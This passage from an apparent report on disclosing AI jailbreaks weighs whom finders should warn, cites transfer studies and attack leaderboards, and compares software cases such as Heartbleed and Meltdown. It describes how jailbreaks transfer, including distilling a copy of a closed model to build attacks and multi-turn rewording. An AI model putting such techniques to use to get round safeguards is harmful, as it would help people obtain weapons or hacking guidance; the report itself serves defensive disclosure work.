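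Publishing only a general description of an attack also hinders research, because other researchers can't rerun the same prompts on a later model to check whether its developer has fixed the problem. 0DIN's subscription offers one solution by giving paying defenders the prompts and the means to detect them. How well this protects the public depends on how carefully 0DIN checks who subscribes, and it leaves out defenders who can't or won't pay.

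Publishing nothing gives attackers the least help, at least until they find the method themselves. The argument for it is strongest when a developer can't fix the problem, as with downloaded copies of open-weight models. But the finder can't know who else has the attack. Three to four weeks before Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about their exploit, other people stumbled on it too.

Whether it is defensible to keep a method from the public depends largely on whether the developers know about it. If Pliny has told them his method, they can work on a fix while the public learns nothing. Otherwise, anyone who discovers the same method can use it against models whose developers have had no chance to prepare. Finders may also struggle to stay silent when companies do nothing about a private report. According to *Time*, Pliny started publishing for that reason, and the possibility of publication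 is one of the few ways a finder can put pressure on an unresponsive company.

Judging by these cases, the best default for a jailbreak seems to be to give developers full details and everyone else a general description, then release the code once developers have had time to respond. Most finders already withhold harmful output. Zou and colleagues, Shah and colleagues and Mukhopadhyay all cut dangerous or offensive material from what they published, although only Shah and colleagues also withheld the prompts that produced it.

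### How far the pattern can be trusted

Most of the finders in the table report warning someone, but hardly any report what happened next. One gave a lead time, and one documented an interface change by the companies it had warned. No finder of a jailbreak reported a confirmed fix by another developer. This may be because jailbreaks are harder to repair than ordinary software flaws, but companies may also have made changes without telling the finder, or the finder may have published too early to see them.

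The cases are also less independent than they look, because Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr co-wrote three of the papers, on automatically generated attack strings, training data extraction and parameter theft. Both worked at Google DeepMind at the time. Warning rivals may be a habit of their circle rather than a general norm, and the table can't show which.

Selection bias is a bigger problem. Researchers who warned developers have a reason to say so, because reviewers and readers approve, while those who warned nobody can leave the subject out. If a finder briefed several companies and then published nothing, the case would not appear at all. The table therefore can't show how often finders give briefings, and the lack of reported leaks is weak evidence that none occurred.

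No one outside has checked most of the claims that developers were warned. The account of the parameter theft has the best support, because an OpenAI employee co-wrote it and the company's interface visibly changed. For the others, readers have only the finder's word that a warning went out and that it contained enough for the recipient to act on. They can reasonably believe that the warning went out, since a named company could easily deny a false claim. It is more doubtful that the warning contained enough, because a finder may honestly regard a short email as a warning even if the recipient can do nothing with it.

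Including dates would settle some of this with almost no added length or risk. Nasr and colleagues gave the dates of discovery and warning and the length of the window in one sentence, and those dates would not have helped an attacker.

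## How does a finder know which other models are affected?

A finder has to test or guess whether an attack works on models it hasn't tried. Guesses can be badly wrong, since an attack like Zou and colleagues' can work well on one leading model and barely affect another. A finder will guess better if it understands why attacks transfer between models, and knowing how tests fail will make it slower to decide that a company's models are unaffected.

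### Why an attack found on one model may work on another

A language model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers called a representation, and prompts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Some researchers think that models from different companies are converging on much the same representations, even when their training differs. If so, a prompt that gets past one model's refusals because its representation resembles that of a harmless request may get past another model's refusals for the same reason.

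Similar training data is another possible cause. Mukhopadhyay, who attacked image generators by rewording requests, suggests that the harmful requests in safety-training data are nearly all phrased in similar ways, so models learn to refuse that phrasing and miss the same request in other words. Any company whose data has that gap would have the same weakness.

Some models are more directly related because a developer trained one to imitate another's answers. This technique, called distillation, is an efficient way to pass on abilities, but it can also make both models vulnerable to the same attacks.

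Even closely related models can respond differently to the same attack, though. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, built attacks using the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and tried them on the 13-billion version. They estimated how much each part of a prompt affected the model's reading of the user's intent. On the smaller model, the text that one attack added to the request accounted for 63% of the effect and outweighed the harmful words. On the larger model it accounted for only 35%, and the model could recognise the request and refuse. Lin and colleagues conclude that such attacks overfit, meaning that the search for an attack tailors it too closely to the model used to build it.

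### How well similarity predicts transfer

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested the idea about representations on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, which made 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful to the attacker).

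The average of the ten scores is the attack's strength on that model, and the highest score shows whether the attack can succeed. If one answer scores 1 and the other nine score 0, the strength is 0.1, but the attack has worked. A finder who collected a single answer would miss that attack nine times out of ten.

To measure similarity, the researchers ran 10,000 harmless prompts through each model and listed, for every prompt, the 100 others with the closest representations. They then divided the number of prompts on both models' lists by the number on at least one. If two lists share 44 prompts, they contain 156 different prompts in total, and the similarity is 44/156, or 0.28. Values above 0.5 were rare.

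Angell and colleagues then checked how well an attack's strength on one model predicted its success on another. The prediction was never poor for very similar models, but results were mixed for dissimilar ones, where strong attacks on one model sometimes worked well on the other. This relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters. High similarity is therefore a good reason to expect transfer, but low similarity doesn't rule it out. These results show how well strength identifies the attacks that will transfer, not how many will. A well-defended model might resist nearly all attacks and still fail against the few strongest.

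This measure requires access to a model's internal numbers, so a finder can't apply it to a closed model. An AI company could measure its own model but not a rival's. Outsiders have to rely on cruder signs, such as whether two models belong to the same family or one was trained on the other's answers.

The researchers also tested the effect of distillation directly. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model (the copy) on the other's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They never asked the original model anything harmful, and they added refusals written by the copy itself to preserve its safety training. In the pair with the largest gain, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, equivalent to going from 44 shared neighbours in 100 to about 59.

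After the copy was trained, attacks that were strong on it succeeded more often on the original in all three pairs. Attacks developed specifically on the copy also transferred better than those developed on the same model before training. The original had not changed, so the copy had become a better model for developing attacks against the original. An attacker could train a copy of a closed model in the same way by collecting its harmless answers, which would give the developer little reason to be suspicious. These results are the study's best evidence that similarity causes transfer, but they aren't conclusive. Measured similarity levelled off early in the training while transfer continued to improve, perhaps because the researchers measured similarity at only one layer of the model.

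Mukhopadhyay's tests included closed models and measured transfer rates. Prompts developed on any one of his three image generators worked on another 52.7% to 56.0% of the time. Those developed on the open-weight Stable Diffusion XL worked as well on the two closed models as prompts developed on one closed model did on the other. It is slightly odd that transferred prompts worked no better on Stable Diffusion XL than on the closed models, since it was by far the weakest of the three in his main test. He used 100 requests and a single AI judge, so the small differences between the rates mean nothing, and the evidence doesn't support an estimate more precise than "about half".

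### Four leading models and the same 1,500 attacks

Angell and colleagues ran their models without the classifiers that companies put around their commercial products. The best comparison of those products is *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley. In July 2026 the team published the results of running the same 1,500 attacks on four leading closed models. The attacks were combinations of 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. A program chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and one experienced tester put together the other 500.

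The harmful requests fell into five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least three quarters of the 72 requests in any one domain. This is narrower than the usual sense of "universal", since an attack could fail in the other four domains and still count.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
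|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The expert's 500 attacks were the same for every model, so at least 116 of them must have been universal on both Grok and Gemini, though not necessarily in the same domain. None of those reached the threshold on the other two models. Some individual techniques helped in every domain on both Grok and Gemini, while others helped only in some cases.

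Timm and colleagues think the robust models did well because of more than a year of work on layered safeguards. Safeguards such as classifiers run outside the model, so a finder can't infer them from how similar two models are. For the same reason, an attack that fails on a developer's own service may still work on the same model at a host with weaker filters.

Results can also change from one version of a model to the next. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal in the biological domain on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the newer model had at least as many universal jailbreaks as the older one.

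### What "none found" means

FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the result for the two strongest models as "not a certificate of safety". The result does show that someone using FAR.AI's tools and mostly public techniques would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak by random search. That helps a company compare models before buying one, but it is much less useful to a finder deciding whether to warn Anthropic or OpenAI.

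The 67 techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, and the team tried 1,500. If 1,000 random tries all fail, then by the usual rule of thumb we can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 0.3%. About 300,000 combinations could still work.

The AI judge also caused misses, overlooking 23.6% of the jailbreaks that human labelers marked as successful. If it overlooked the same share of every attack's successes, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% threshold. The errors probably aren't spread that evenly, since hundreds of attacks passed the threshold on Grok, but an attack that actually worked on just over 75% of requests could easily have failed. Timm and colleagues reasonably say that the errors don't change the ranking of the models, but they matter more to a finder who wants to know whether one attack works on one model.

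Most importantly, FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which the team says can be particularly effective against the most robust models. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), researchers at Cisco, the network equipment company, attacked 15 closed models with single prompts and with longer conversations in which the attacker could adjust. In the longer conversations, the success rate rose from the low single digits to between 11% and 16% against Claude models, and from about 18% to 73% against Gemini 3 Pro. Amazon's Nova models resisted the attacks better in the longer conversations. A finder who tried either format alone would have missed some of the affected companies.

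A model's settings also affect whether an attack works. Turning on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of Cisco's longer attacks by more than 40 percentage points. A finder who tests with reasoning on could therefore find no problem in a model that most customers use with reasoning off.

Other evidence suggests that the strongest models are hard to break rather than unbreakable. Xander Davies leads a team that tests safeguards for the major AI companies. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk that mentions recent work on GPT-5, he reports that his team had broken every leading system it tested, though with increasing effort. Pliny claimed in June to have got past Fable 5's safeguards, a month before FAR.AI's tests of that model found nothing. Both could be right, because Pliny may have used a kind of attack that FAR.AI left out, or Anthropic may have blocked his method in the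 meantime.

Newer models fail so rarely that a short test would probably miss the problem. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, puts the chance that a single attempt breaks GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical-weapons safeguards at 1.4%. If attempts were independent, a finder who made ten would see no failures 87% of the time, while an attacker who made 100 would get through about three times in four. Real attempts aren't independent, and persistence may help attackers more than this calculation suggests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan found chemical and biological safeguards weakening under sustained pressure.

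### From test results to a list of names

Suppose the finder in the earlier hypothetical case knows at first only that the jailbreak works on model A. The finder sends the same 40 harmful requests to all four models, using the exact prompts that worked on A. For the models where those prompts fail, the finder then adapts the attack, rewording it and spreading it over several turns while keeping the same idea. The results below are invented.

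| Model | Same prompts as for A | Attack rebuilt for the model |
|---|---|---|
| A (closed) | 34 of 40 | Not tried |
| B (closed) | 14 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| C (closed) | 0 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| D (open-weight) | 32 of 40 | Not tried |

If the finder stopped after the first column and used FAR.AI's 75% threshold, it would warn only the developers of A and D. That threshold suits a ranking of models but is too strict for a warning, because an attack that works on 14 of 40 dangerous requests is worth reporting. Warning developers after any successful attack would add B but still leave out C, although zero successes in 40 requests is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

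The finder learns that C is affected only by running the rebuilt attack. Timm and colleagues rebuilt most of their public techniques because they expected developers to have blocked widely circulated prompts word for word, while the mechanism behind them would still transfer. C's developer needs 12 weeks for a fix, the longest of the three, so a finder who ran only the easiest test would have left out the company that needed the most time.

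Wrongly concluding that a model is affected is less serious than missing one that is. Angell and colleagues found that weak judges often count an answer as a successful jailbreak just because the model didn't refuse, even when the answer is harmless. A finder with such a judge would warn some companies unnecessarily, which would take up some of their staff's time and add to the number of people who could leak the attack.

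A finder can't test models that haven't been released. In July 2026 an outsider could test GPT-5.6 Sol but not GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September. An attack that worked on Sol might not have worked on Astra, which OpenAI describes as significantly more robust to jailbreaks. But a newer model can also be weaker in some respects, as Grok's record shows. Only the developer can test a model before release, which is a reason for the finder to list companies rather than models and let each company test its own unreleased models.

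Testing can also cause trouble for the finder. A company's terms of use may forbid attempts to get round its safeguards, and the company may soon close an account that sends hundreds of requests about weapons. The risk is more awkward when the finder works for a competitor. Asking for permission first, as Carlini and colleagues did with OpenAI, reduces that risk. It also alerts the company to a problem, so the request can serve as the start of a briefing. The finder can run D privately, so they need no such approval if its licence allows testing.

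A sensible rule is to brief a developer if the attack works on its model, or if the test fails but there is another reason to suspect the model is vulnerable. Such reasons include a shared model family, signs of distillation, or an attack that relies on something all language models do, as many-shot jailbreaking does. This comes close to Transluce's standard of reasonable belief. In doubtful cases, the finder can send developers a short description of the attack and offer the details to any willing to run the test themselves.

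FAR.AI also gave developers material to check for themselves. It shared an unredacted report with leading AI companies before publication, to correct errors and help them improve their safeguards, and sent the affected companies full transcripts of successful attacks. The last round of tests took place in the week of 13 July and the leaderboard went public on 29 July, so developers had the final results for at most a little over two weeks before publication.

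## Who gets told, and what happens to those who are not?

A finder that knows which companies an attack affects may still warn only some of them. Finders of AI attacks have published too little about their briefings to show how much this harms the companies they leave out. The evidence from software is much better. In April 2014, a few companies had between three and 17 days to deal with a flaw called Heartbleed before it became public, and many others had no warning.

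### Heartbleed

Heartbleed was a bug in OpenSSL, the encryption software that many websites use to protect their traffic. Anyone who could connect to a vulnerable server could read parts of its memory, which might hold passwords or encryption keys. The bug had been in OpenSSL's public releases for two years, and adding one small check fixed it. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues pieced together who learned about the bug and when.

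| Date in 2014 | Who learned of the flaw |
|---|---|
| 21 March | Google, which found it and patched its own servers |
| 31 March | CloudFlare, which carries traffic for many websites and patched its systems |
| 1 April | OpenSSL's core team, from Google |
| 2 April | Codenomicon, a Finnish security firm that found it independently |
| 4 April | Akamai, another carrier of web traffic, which patched its systems |
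| 6–7 April | Several distributors of the Linux operating system |
| 7 April | Everyone else |

CloudFlare had a fix in place the day before Google told OpenSSL, which maintained the faulty code. The Illawarra Mercury's *Google selfish over Heartbleed security bug disclosure* lists Facebook among the other companies that got early notice. Those that got none included Amazon's cloud business, Yahoo, Twitter, the network equipment makers Cisco and Juniper, and the Linux distributor Ubuntu. Google told OpenSSL that it had warned "some infrastructure providers under embargo" but never said publicly which ones.

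*OpenSSL 1.0.1 TLS/DTLS hearbeat information disclosure CVE-2014-0160* (Seifried, 2014), a mailing-list message from the security team at Red Hat, another Linux distributor, explains that OpenSSL and Red Hat planned to give other distributors about two days' warning before making the flaw public on 9 April. But on 7 April, Finland's national cyber security centre told OpenSSL that Codenomicon had also found the flaw, and OpenSSL published that day. Seifried's understanding was that OpenSSL thought attackers had probably found it too, since two groups already had.

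At least 44 of the 100 most visited websites had been vulnerable before the fix. A scan of 10,000 popular sites 22 hours after publication found 630 still open, including Yahoo. Attack attempts began within a day and eventually came from almost 700 sources. Durumeric and colleagues found no earlier attempts in traffic records from four sites. The 500 most popular sites were all safe within 48 hours, but 3% of the encrypted sites among the top million were still vulnerable almost two months later.

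Early notice doesn't explain all of that difference, and some of the notice was close to worthless. On the morning of 7 April, Red Hat sent other Linux distributors an email that gave no details but offered them on request. Debian had this notice and Ubuntu did not, yet the times in *Cauterizing OpenSSL's heartbleed (the aftermath)* (Perez, 2014) show that they released their fixes about 12 minutes apart, some four hours after the announcement. CloudFlare and Akamai had days of notice and were safe before the flaw became public.

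Direct warnings can help even after a vulnerability is public. Three weeks after Heartbleed was disclosed, Durumeric and colleagues began contacting the operators of servers that were still vulnerable. They sent the warnings in two waves so that they could compare operators they had contacted with those they hadn't yet. The warnings increased patching by 47%, even though every operator could already have read about Heartbleed in the news.

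### From unequal notice to unequal exposure

Before publication, every company with the flaw has much the same problem, and few people know how to exploit it. Publication gives the method to all attackers on the same day. Companies that were not warned only start their repairs then, when warned companies have already done some or all of theirs.

Suppose a company needs F weeks to build a fix and the finder publishes W weeks after warning it. The company stays vulnerable for F − W weeks after publication, or not at all if W is at least F. Without a warning, it stays vulnerable for all F weeks. The warning therefore shortens that period by F or W weeks, whichever is smaller. In the earlier hypothetical case, model C's developer needs 12 weeks for a fix. If the finder publishes in week 6, C is exposed for six weeks with a warning and 12 without.

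Giving the other companies more time doesn't protect C if C's developer doesn't know about the attack. Even if the finder waited six months before publishing, C would still be exposed for 12 weeks afterwards.

Unequal exposure also has a different effect with jailbreaks than it had with Heartbleed. An attacker who wanted Yahoo users' passwords had to attack Yahoo, but someone who wants instructions for a weapon can get them from any model capable of writing them. Timm and colleagues warn that terrorists stopped by one model's safeguards could "shop around" for another. If models A and B are fixed and C isn't, many attackers will move to C. The people harmed may have no connection with C's developer or its customers, so warning only the best-known companies may protect those companies' reputations much more than the public.

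### A finder that is also a competitor

Google fixed its own servers at least 11 days before it told OpenSSL. The Australian computer scientist Willy Susilo called this selfish. The security analyst Patrick Gray thought it perfectly reasonable, and said 11 more days made little difference to a bug that was two years old. Casey Ellis, who runs a company that pays researchers for finding flaws, told the Illawarra Mercury that leaving Google's own users unprotected would have been irresponsible, but that people who did not need to know about the flaw had also learned of it.

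An AI laboratory that finds a transferable jailbreak in its own model has the same incentive, and Ellis's point about its users applies equally. The problem arises when it makes its rivals wait until it has finished its own fix. If A's developer finds the attack, tells the others immediately and publishes in week 6, B is safe and C is exposed for six weeks. If it spends two weeks on its own fix before telling them and still publishes in week 6, B is exposed for two weeks and C for eight. The delay gives A's developer only a lower chance of a leak during those two weeks and possibly a commercial advantage.

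Developers of closed models can protect their own customers with less risk to everyone else's. Attackers can study a software patch to find the flaw it fixes, whereas a change to a closed model happens on the developer's servers. Persistent jailbreakers might notice that a kind of prompt has stopped working, but they would learn much less from that. A laboratory therefore has little reason to delay either its own fix or its warning to others.

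### Who tends to be left out

Gray also said that the best networks for sharing such news are informal and rest on personal trust. That may keep a secret well, but it means that being told depends on personal connections. People close to the companies told the Illawarra Mercury that Facebook and CloudFlare staff regularly talked to Google's security engineers, which is probably how they heard about Heartbleed.

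In AI, the evidence about who is left out is patchy. Prominent European developers, at least, don't seem to be routinely excluded. In the cases above, finders warned companies including Mistral in France, Stability AI in Britain, and the developer of Falcon in Abu Dhabi.

Chinese developers are more likely to be left out. None of the finders compared earlier named one as a recipient. This may be partly because finders often test only the best-known American models, as FAR.AI did for its leaderboard. FAR.AI hasn't listed the companies that saw its unredacted report before publication. It now offers the report on request to frontier developers, governments and established security researchers, with no stated limit by country, but a developer has to know about the report to request it. FAR.AI also used a jailbroken version of the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of its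 harmful test requests, so Chinese models are also within reach of people who break safeguards.

The evidence about smaller developers is indirect. Most are outside the Frontier Model Forum and its information exchange. Less popular websites were slow to fix Heartbleed, which suggests that small organisations need more help than large ones even when a flaw is public. A small AI developer may have nobody whose job is to read warnings about jailbreaks.

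Hosts can also not be told in advance, as happened to Amazon's cloud business in 2014. Transluce's disclosure policy says it may give details of a transferable flaw to other platforms hosting the affected systems, but it does not promise to do so.

Makers of products built on the models are the hardest to reach because there are so many of them. CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD*, on disclosure involving many companies, says that a coordinator is "almost guaranteed" to miss some downstream vendor or to have some vendors ready while others are still catching up. Notice at this scale is still possible, as CERT/CC showed when it identified more than 23,000 apps affected by one problem and coordinated with thousands of vendors. But thousands of recipients are unlikely to keep a jailbreak secret, and many makers of AI products don't need an early warning because their products send every request to the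 model developer's own servers, where the developer's fix will protect them. Makers do need one if they run their own copy of a model or rely on their own filters.

Sometimes nobody looks for the other affected companies. FIRST gives the example of httpoxy, a flaw in a common way of connecting web servers to programs. Someone discovered it in 2001, and others rediscovered it many times, but nobody investigated how it affected similar products until 2016, when attackers were already using it. The investigation led to 14 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

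### When the warning arrives and nothing happens

A company can also stay unprotected after a finder has warned it. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak of its model, using the company's address for problems with its models. He included screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, one of which was redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*.

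FIRST advises everyone involved in a disclosure to acknowledge each message, so this disclosure to xAI failed by the usual software standard. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI ignored the report or acted on it. Grok 4.5's poor result in FAR.AI's tests shows that xAI's safeguards were still weak in July 2026, but it doesn't show whether Barton-Cooper's method was among those that worked.

As of August 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (by then SpaceXAI) all excluded jailbreaks from any programmes they had for reporting vulnerabilities. Google directed people to the feedback buttons in its products because, it said, fixing these problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons, but received no acknowledgement and found no way to describe a method instead of a single bad answer. They also dispute Google's reasoning, since some defences can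 block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples.

OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes that pay for reports of jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But researchers must first be admitted and sign a confidentiality agreement, which may not clearly allow them to report the same attack to a second company. A researcher who reports to one company first could therefore lose the freedom to warn others. The clearest improvement is Anthropic's newer, unpaid channel for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Anyone can use it without such an agreement, and Anthropic explicitly allows them to tell other affected vendors.

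Barton-Cooper and Gleave are finders themselves, so they present only one side. They suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from answering, because a record of known risks could help someone sue for negligence. This is plausible, but they have no direct evidence that it explains any particular silence, which an overloaded inbox could also cause.

A rival laboratory that finds an attack probably has an easier time reporting it than a member of the public, because it can call somebody it knows. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, and Barton-Cooper have needed personal contacts to get attention for their findings. Gleave has many such contacts, but he says that companies listen, dispute how serious the findings are, and decide alone when to update their safeguards. Informal contacts therefore affect both who hears about an attack and whose warnings get read.

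Transluce may also give no advance notice to a company that has no reasonable disclosure policy offering researchers legal protection, or that has a record of retaliating against them. This protects researchers and gives companies a reason to treat them better. But withholding notice can affect the company's customers and anyone harmed with the help of a jailbroken model, who had no say in the policy.

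### Telling everyone at once or in stages

A finder who has chosen whom to warn must still decide whether to warn them all on the same day. Barton-Cooper and Gleave favour having an independent organisation tell all affected laboratories and the relevant government bodies at once. The alternative is to tell the most exposed first, such as the company that needs longest to build a fix, and the others later, so that fewer people know about the attack for the whole period before publication.

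Neither FIRST nor CERT/CC prescribes a single order for telling vendors. FIRST advises vendors to know their peers and agree timetables with them, and suggests using a coordinator when there are many. CERT/CC's *Response Pacing* focuses on what to do when vendor A is ready to release before vendor B. Waiting leaves A's customers vulnerable for longer, while releasing early puts B's customers at extra risk. In software, the usual answer is for A to wait. CERT/CC warns that a vendor that repeatedly releases early will probably be left out of future cases.

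The threat of being left out of future briefings is weaker in AI. It depends on the same coordinators and vendors dealing with each other repeatedly, but AI briefings have come from different finders at irregular intervals, so a company that breaks one embargo may have little to lose with the next finder. Developers of closed models also have less need to break an embargo, since they can put a fix in place without announcing it.

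The table shows both orders for the hypothetical case, in which fixes take 2, 6 and 12 weeks for A, B and C. The finder plans to publish in week 6 but, as with Heartbleed, somebody else may find the attack and force earlier publication. The figures are the number of weeks each model stays vulnerable after publication.

| Who gets a warning, and when | Published in week 6 as planned | Published in week 3 |
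|---|---|---|
| A, B and C in week 0 | A 0, B 0, C 6 | A 0, B 3, C 9 |
| Only A and B, both in week 0 | A 0, B 0, C 12 | A 0, B 3, C 12 |
| Only A and B: B in week 0, A in week 4 | A 0, B 0, C 12 | A 2, B 3, C 12 |

When only A and B get a warning, the two orders work equally well if everything goes to plan. Staging the warnings keeps A's staff from knowing for four weeks, which slightly lowers the risk of a leak, but it leaves A exposed for two weeks if publication comes early. Neither order helps C, which loses six weeks by being left out if publication happens on the planned date. That loss is larger than any difference between the two orders.

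Staging the warnings also requires the finder to know in advance how long each company needs, which it usually learns only by telling them. The safer default is to warn everyone at once. A short delay in warning the others still makes sense if the finder needs one company's help to confirm that the attack is real.

### Reasons to leave a developer out

The most common argument for a short list is the risk of a leak. Gray said that groups with advance notice "always leak like sieves". CERT/CC accepts that a coordinator may have to withhold notice from a vendor that can't be trusted to cooperate.

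The example gives some idea of how large the risk of a leak must be to justify leaving out C. If the finder doesn't warn C's developer, only C is exposed after publication in week 6, for 12 weeks. If the finder does and nothing leaks, C is exposed for six weeks. If C's developer makes the attack public on the first day, A is exposed for two weeks, B for six and C for 12, a total of 20. By this count, the finder should warn C's developer unless the chance of an immediate leak is above about 43%. A leak in week 3 would bring the total to 12, the same as leaving C out.

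The calculation assumes that a week of exposure is equally bad for every model, which may not be true. A leak to a few criminals could also do more harm than a public one. A working draft from NTIA (2015), a US government telecommunications agency, ranks such silent leaks as worse because the companies still believe the embargo is holding. Perhaps most importantly, the leak would harm A and B, while the warning benefits C. If A's developer is the finder, it may care more about its own customers than about the total harm. Still, 43% is a high threshold, which is a good reason to exclude companies only on evidence about their conduct, such as a previous leak.

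Another argument is that some developers have no safeguards to update. Warning a company that releases only open-weight models and runs no service of its own increases the risk of a leak and has little immediate benefit, though the company could use the warning when building its next model or advising hosts. But an early warning could prompt a developer that hasn't built classifiers to add defences. Timm and colleagues say that companies can meet their minimum standard with publicly described defences that several developers already use.

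National security is the hardest reason to assess. An American laboratory may not want to give a Chinese competitor a working attack on American models, especially one that elicits help with weapons or hacking. The concern is reasonable, but it applies mainly to the weeks before publication, because a paper that includes the method will give it to everyone. The finder could send the Chinese company a general description and results from the company's own model, without prompts that work on other developers' models. This would be less useful than full details, and the Debian example shows that a vague warning may achieve little if it arrives only hours before publication. With several weeks' notice, the company could at least start its own tests.

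Worries about governments can also keep them off the list. Nextgov's *Google Knew About Heartbleed and Didn't Tell the Government* (2014) reported that Google told nobody in the US government before the flaw became public. A technologist at the American Civil Liberties Union told Nextgov that companies might hesitate to cooperate after the revelations about National Security Agency surveillance. An AI company today might worry instead that officials would restrict its model, as they did with Claude Fable 5 in 2026. If the government runs services on the affected models, leaving it out exposes those services, as it would for any other customer with its own safeguards to update.

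## How would a briefing leak?

In three well-documented software cases from 2017 and 2018, recipients breaking their word was only a small part of the problem, though that is the kind of leak finders usually worry about. Outsiders worked out one secret from public code, one project released its fix weeks before everybody else, and a public warning led people to explain the third flaw a day early.

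### Meltdown and Spectre

Meltdown and Spectre are flaws in the design of computer processors. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions it will need next and runs them in advance, then discards the results if the prediction was wrong. The discarded work leaves traces that a malicious program can use to read passwords and other protected data. Horn, a researcher on Google's Project Zero team, reported the problem to the chip makers Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June 2017 (Horn, 2018).

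Google's Project Zero normally publishes after 90 days. In a letter to Congress, Intel (2018) said Google extended the deadline to 9 January 2018 after consulting the companies working on fixes, which set the embargo at 222 days. Once the fixes were far enough along, Intel told some customers about the flaws, including computer makers and cloud providers, on condition that they keep the information confidential until that date.

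Operating systems needed changes too, and Linux developers do much of their work in public. Art Manion, testifying to a Senate committee on behalf of CERT/CC, said that public information about the flaws started to appear in November 2017 (*Written Testimony of Art Manion*, 2018). According to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*, experts then noticed that operating-system developers were preparing patches for what looked like a critical processor flaw. A TechPowerUp forum post quoting Ars Technica says an AMD developer very nearly revealed the flaw in a Linux patch just after Christmas.

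The technology site The Register published reports on the flaws, and Google released the details on 3 January, six days early. Google's *Today's CPU vulnerability* (2018) attributes the early release to "existing public reports and growing speculation in the press and security research community". On the same day Machek (2018), in *KAISER, fun with the CPUs*, guessed that half the readers of the Linux kernel mailing list already knew. Members of the embargo could avoid talking about the flaw, but they couldn't fix Linux without showing outsiders that something was wrong.

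The early disclosure hurt those who had been told last. Packet Storm's *Lawmakers Not Happy Chip Flaws Were Kept From Industry* reports that the security team of FreeBSD, another operating system, learned of the flaws only in late December and on 3 January couldn't estimate when its patches would be ready. Some of the released fixes were faulty. One Microsoft update for older versions of Windows let any user read protected memory and take complete control of the computer. Manion blamed such errors on the complexity of the problem and, in some cases, on lack of time.

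Intel had planned to brief governments shortly before 9 January, but the flaws came out early, so the US government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, learned of them from the public announcement. Intel had not thought it necessary to tell US authorities because no hackers had used the flaws, according to techpartner.news' *Intel didn't tell US govt about Meltdown, Spectre until they went public*. Senators were annoyed that Intel had reportedly told Chinese customers first, according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018). MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy* quotes Senator John Thune naming Huawei among them. Neither report offers evidence that anyone misused the early notice. Manion pointed out that even Microsoft's programme for warning governments would have failed here, since it gives them five days' notice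 and the flaws came out six days early.

In its defence, Intel said that significant fixes were already in place when the news leaked. Manion largely agreed, calling the process "reasonably successful", but he thought the companies had put too much emphasis on preventing early disclosure. In his experience, a case this large was unlikely to stay secret through a long embargo.

### KRACK

KRACK is an attack on WPA2, the standard that protected nearly all Wi-Fi networks in 2017. The weakness was in the standard itself, so almost every product that followed it correctly was vulnerable, and each vendor had to fix its own products.

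In mid-July 2017, Mathy Vanhoef, who discovered the attack, told the vendors whose products he had tested. On 15 July he told OpenBSD, a free operating system, and sent it a suggested fix. OpenBSD's leader objected to holding back the fix, and Vanhoef agreed that it could be released quietly. He then expected to publish around the end of August. But the vendors' replies persuaded him that the problem was much wider than he had thought, so he asked CERT/CC for help, and it sent a broad notice to vendors on 28 August. OpenBSD released its patch two days later. Vanhoef published on 16 October, so anyone could study the patch for 47 days before then.

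He later called the agreement a bad decision, because others might have rediscovered the flaw by inspecting the code. In the mailing-list thread *OpenBSD Repremianded for Patching Krack Attacks Vunerability*, Raúl quotes that explanation and complains that OpenBSD will now get later warnings because it fixes things quickly. Fichtner (2017) replies in the same thread that 30 August fits the original deadline, so OpenBSD had hardly acted early. Both sides have a point, since OpenBSD kept to the original schedule after the other vendors' date had moved.

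There is no public sign that anyone worked out the attack from the patch, so the risk Vanhoef took with KRACK appears not to have led to a leak. He decided to notify OpenBSD closer to the end of future embargoes. Manion describes the same option for any vendor that advertises a short embargo period.

### EFAIL

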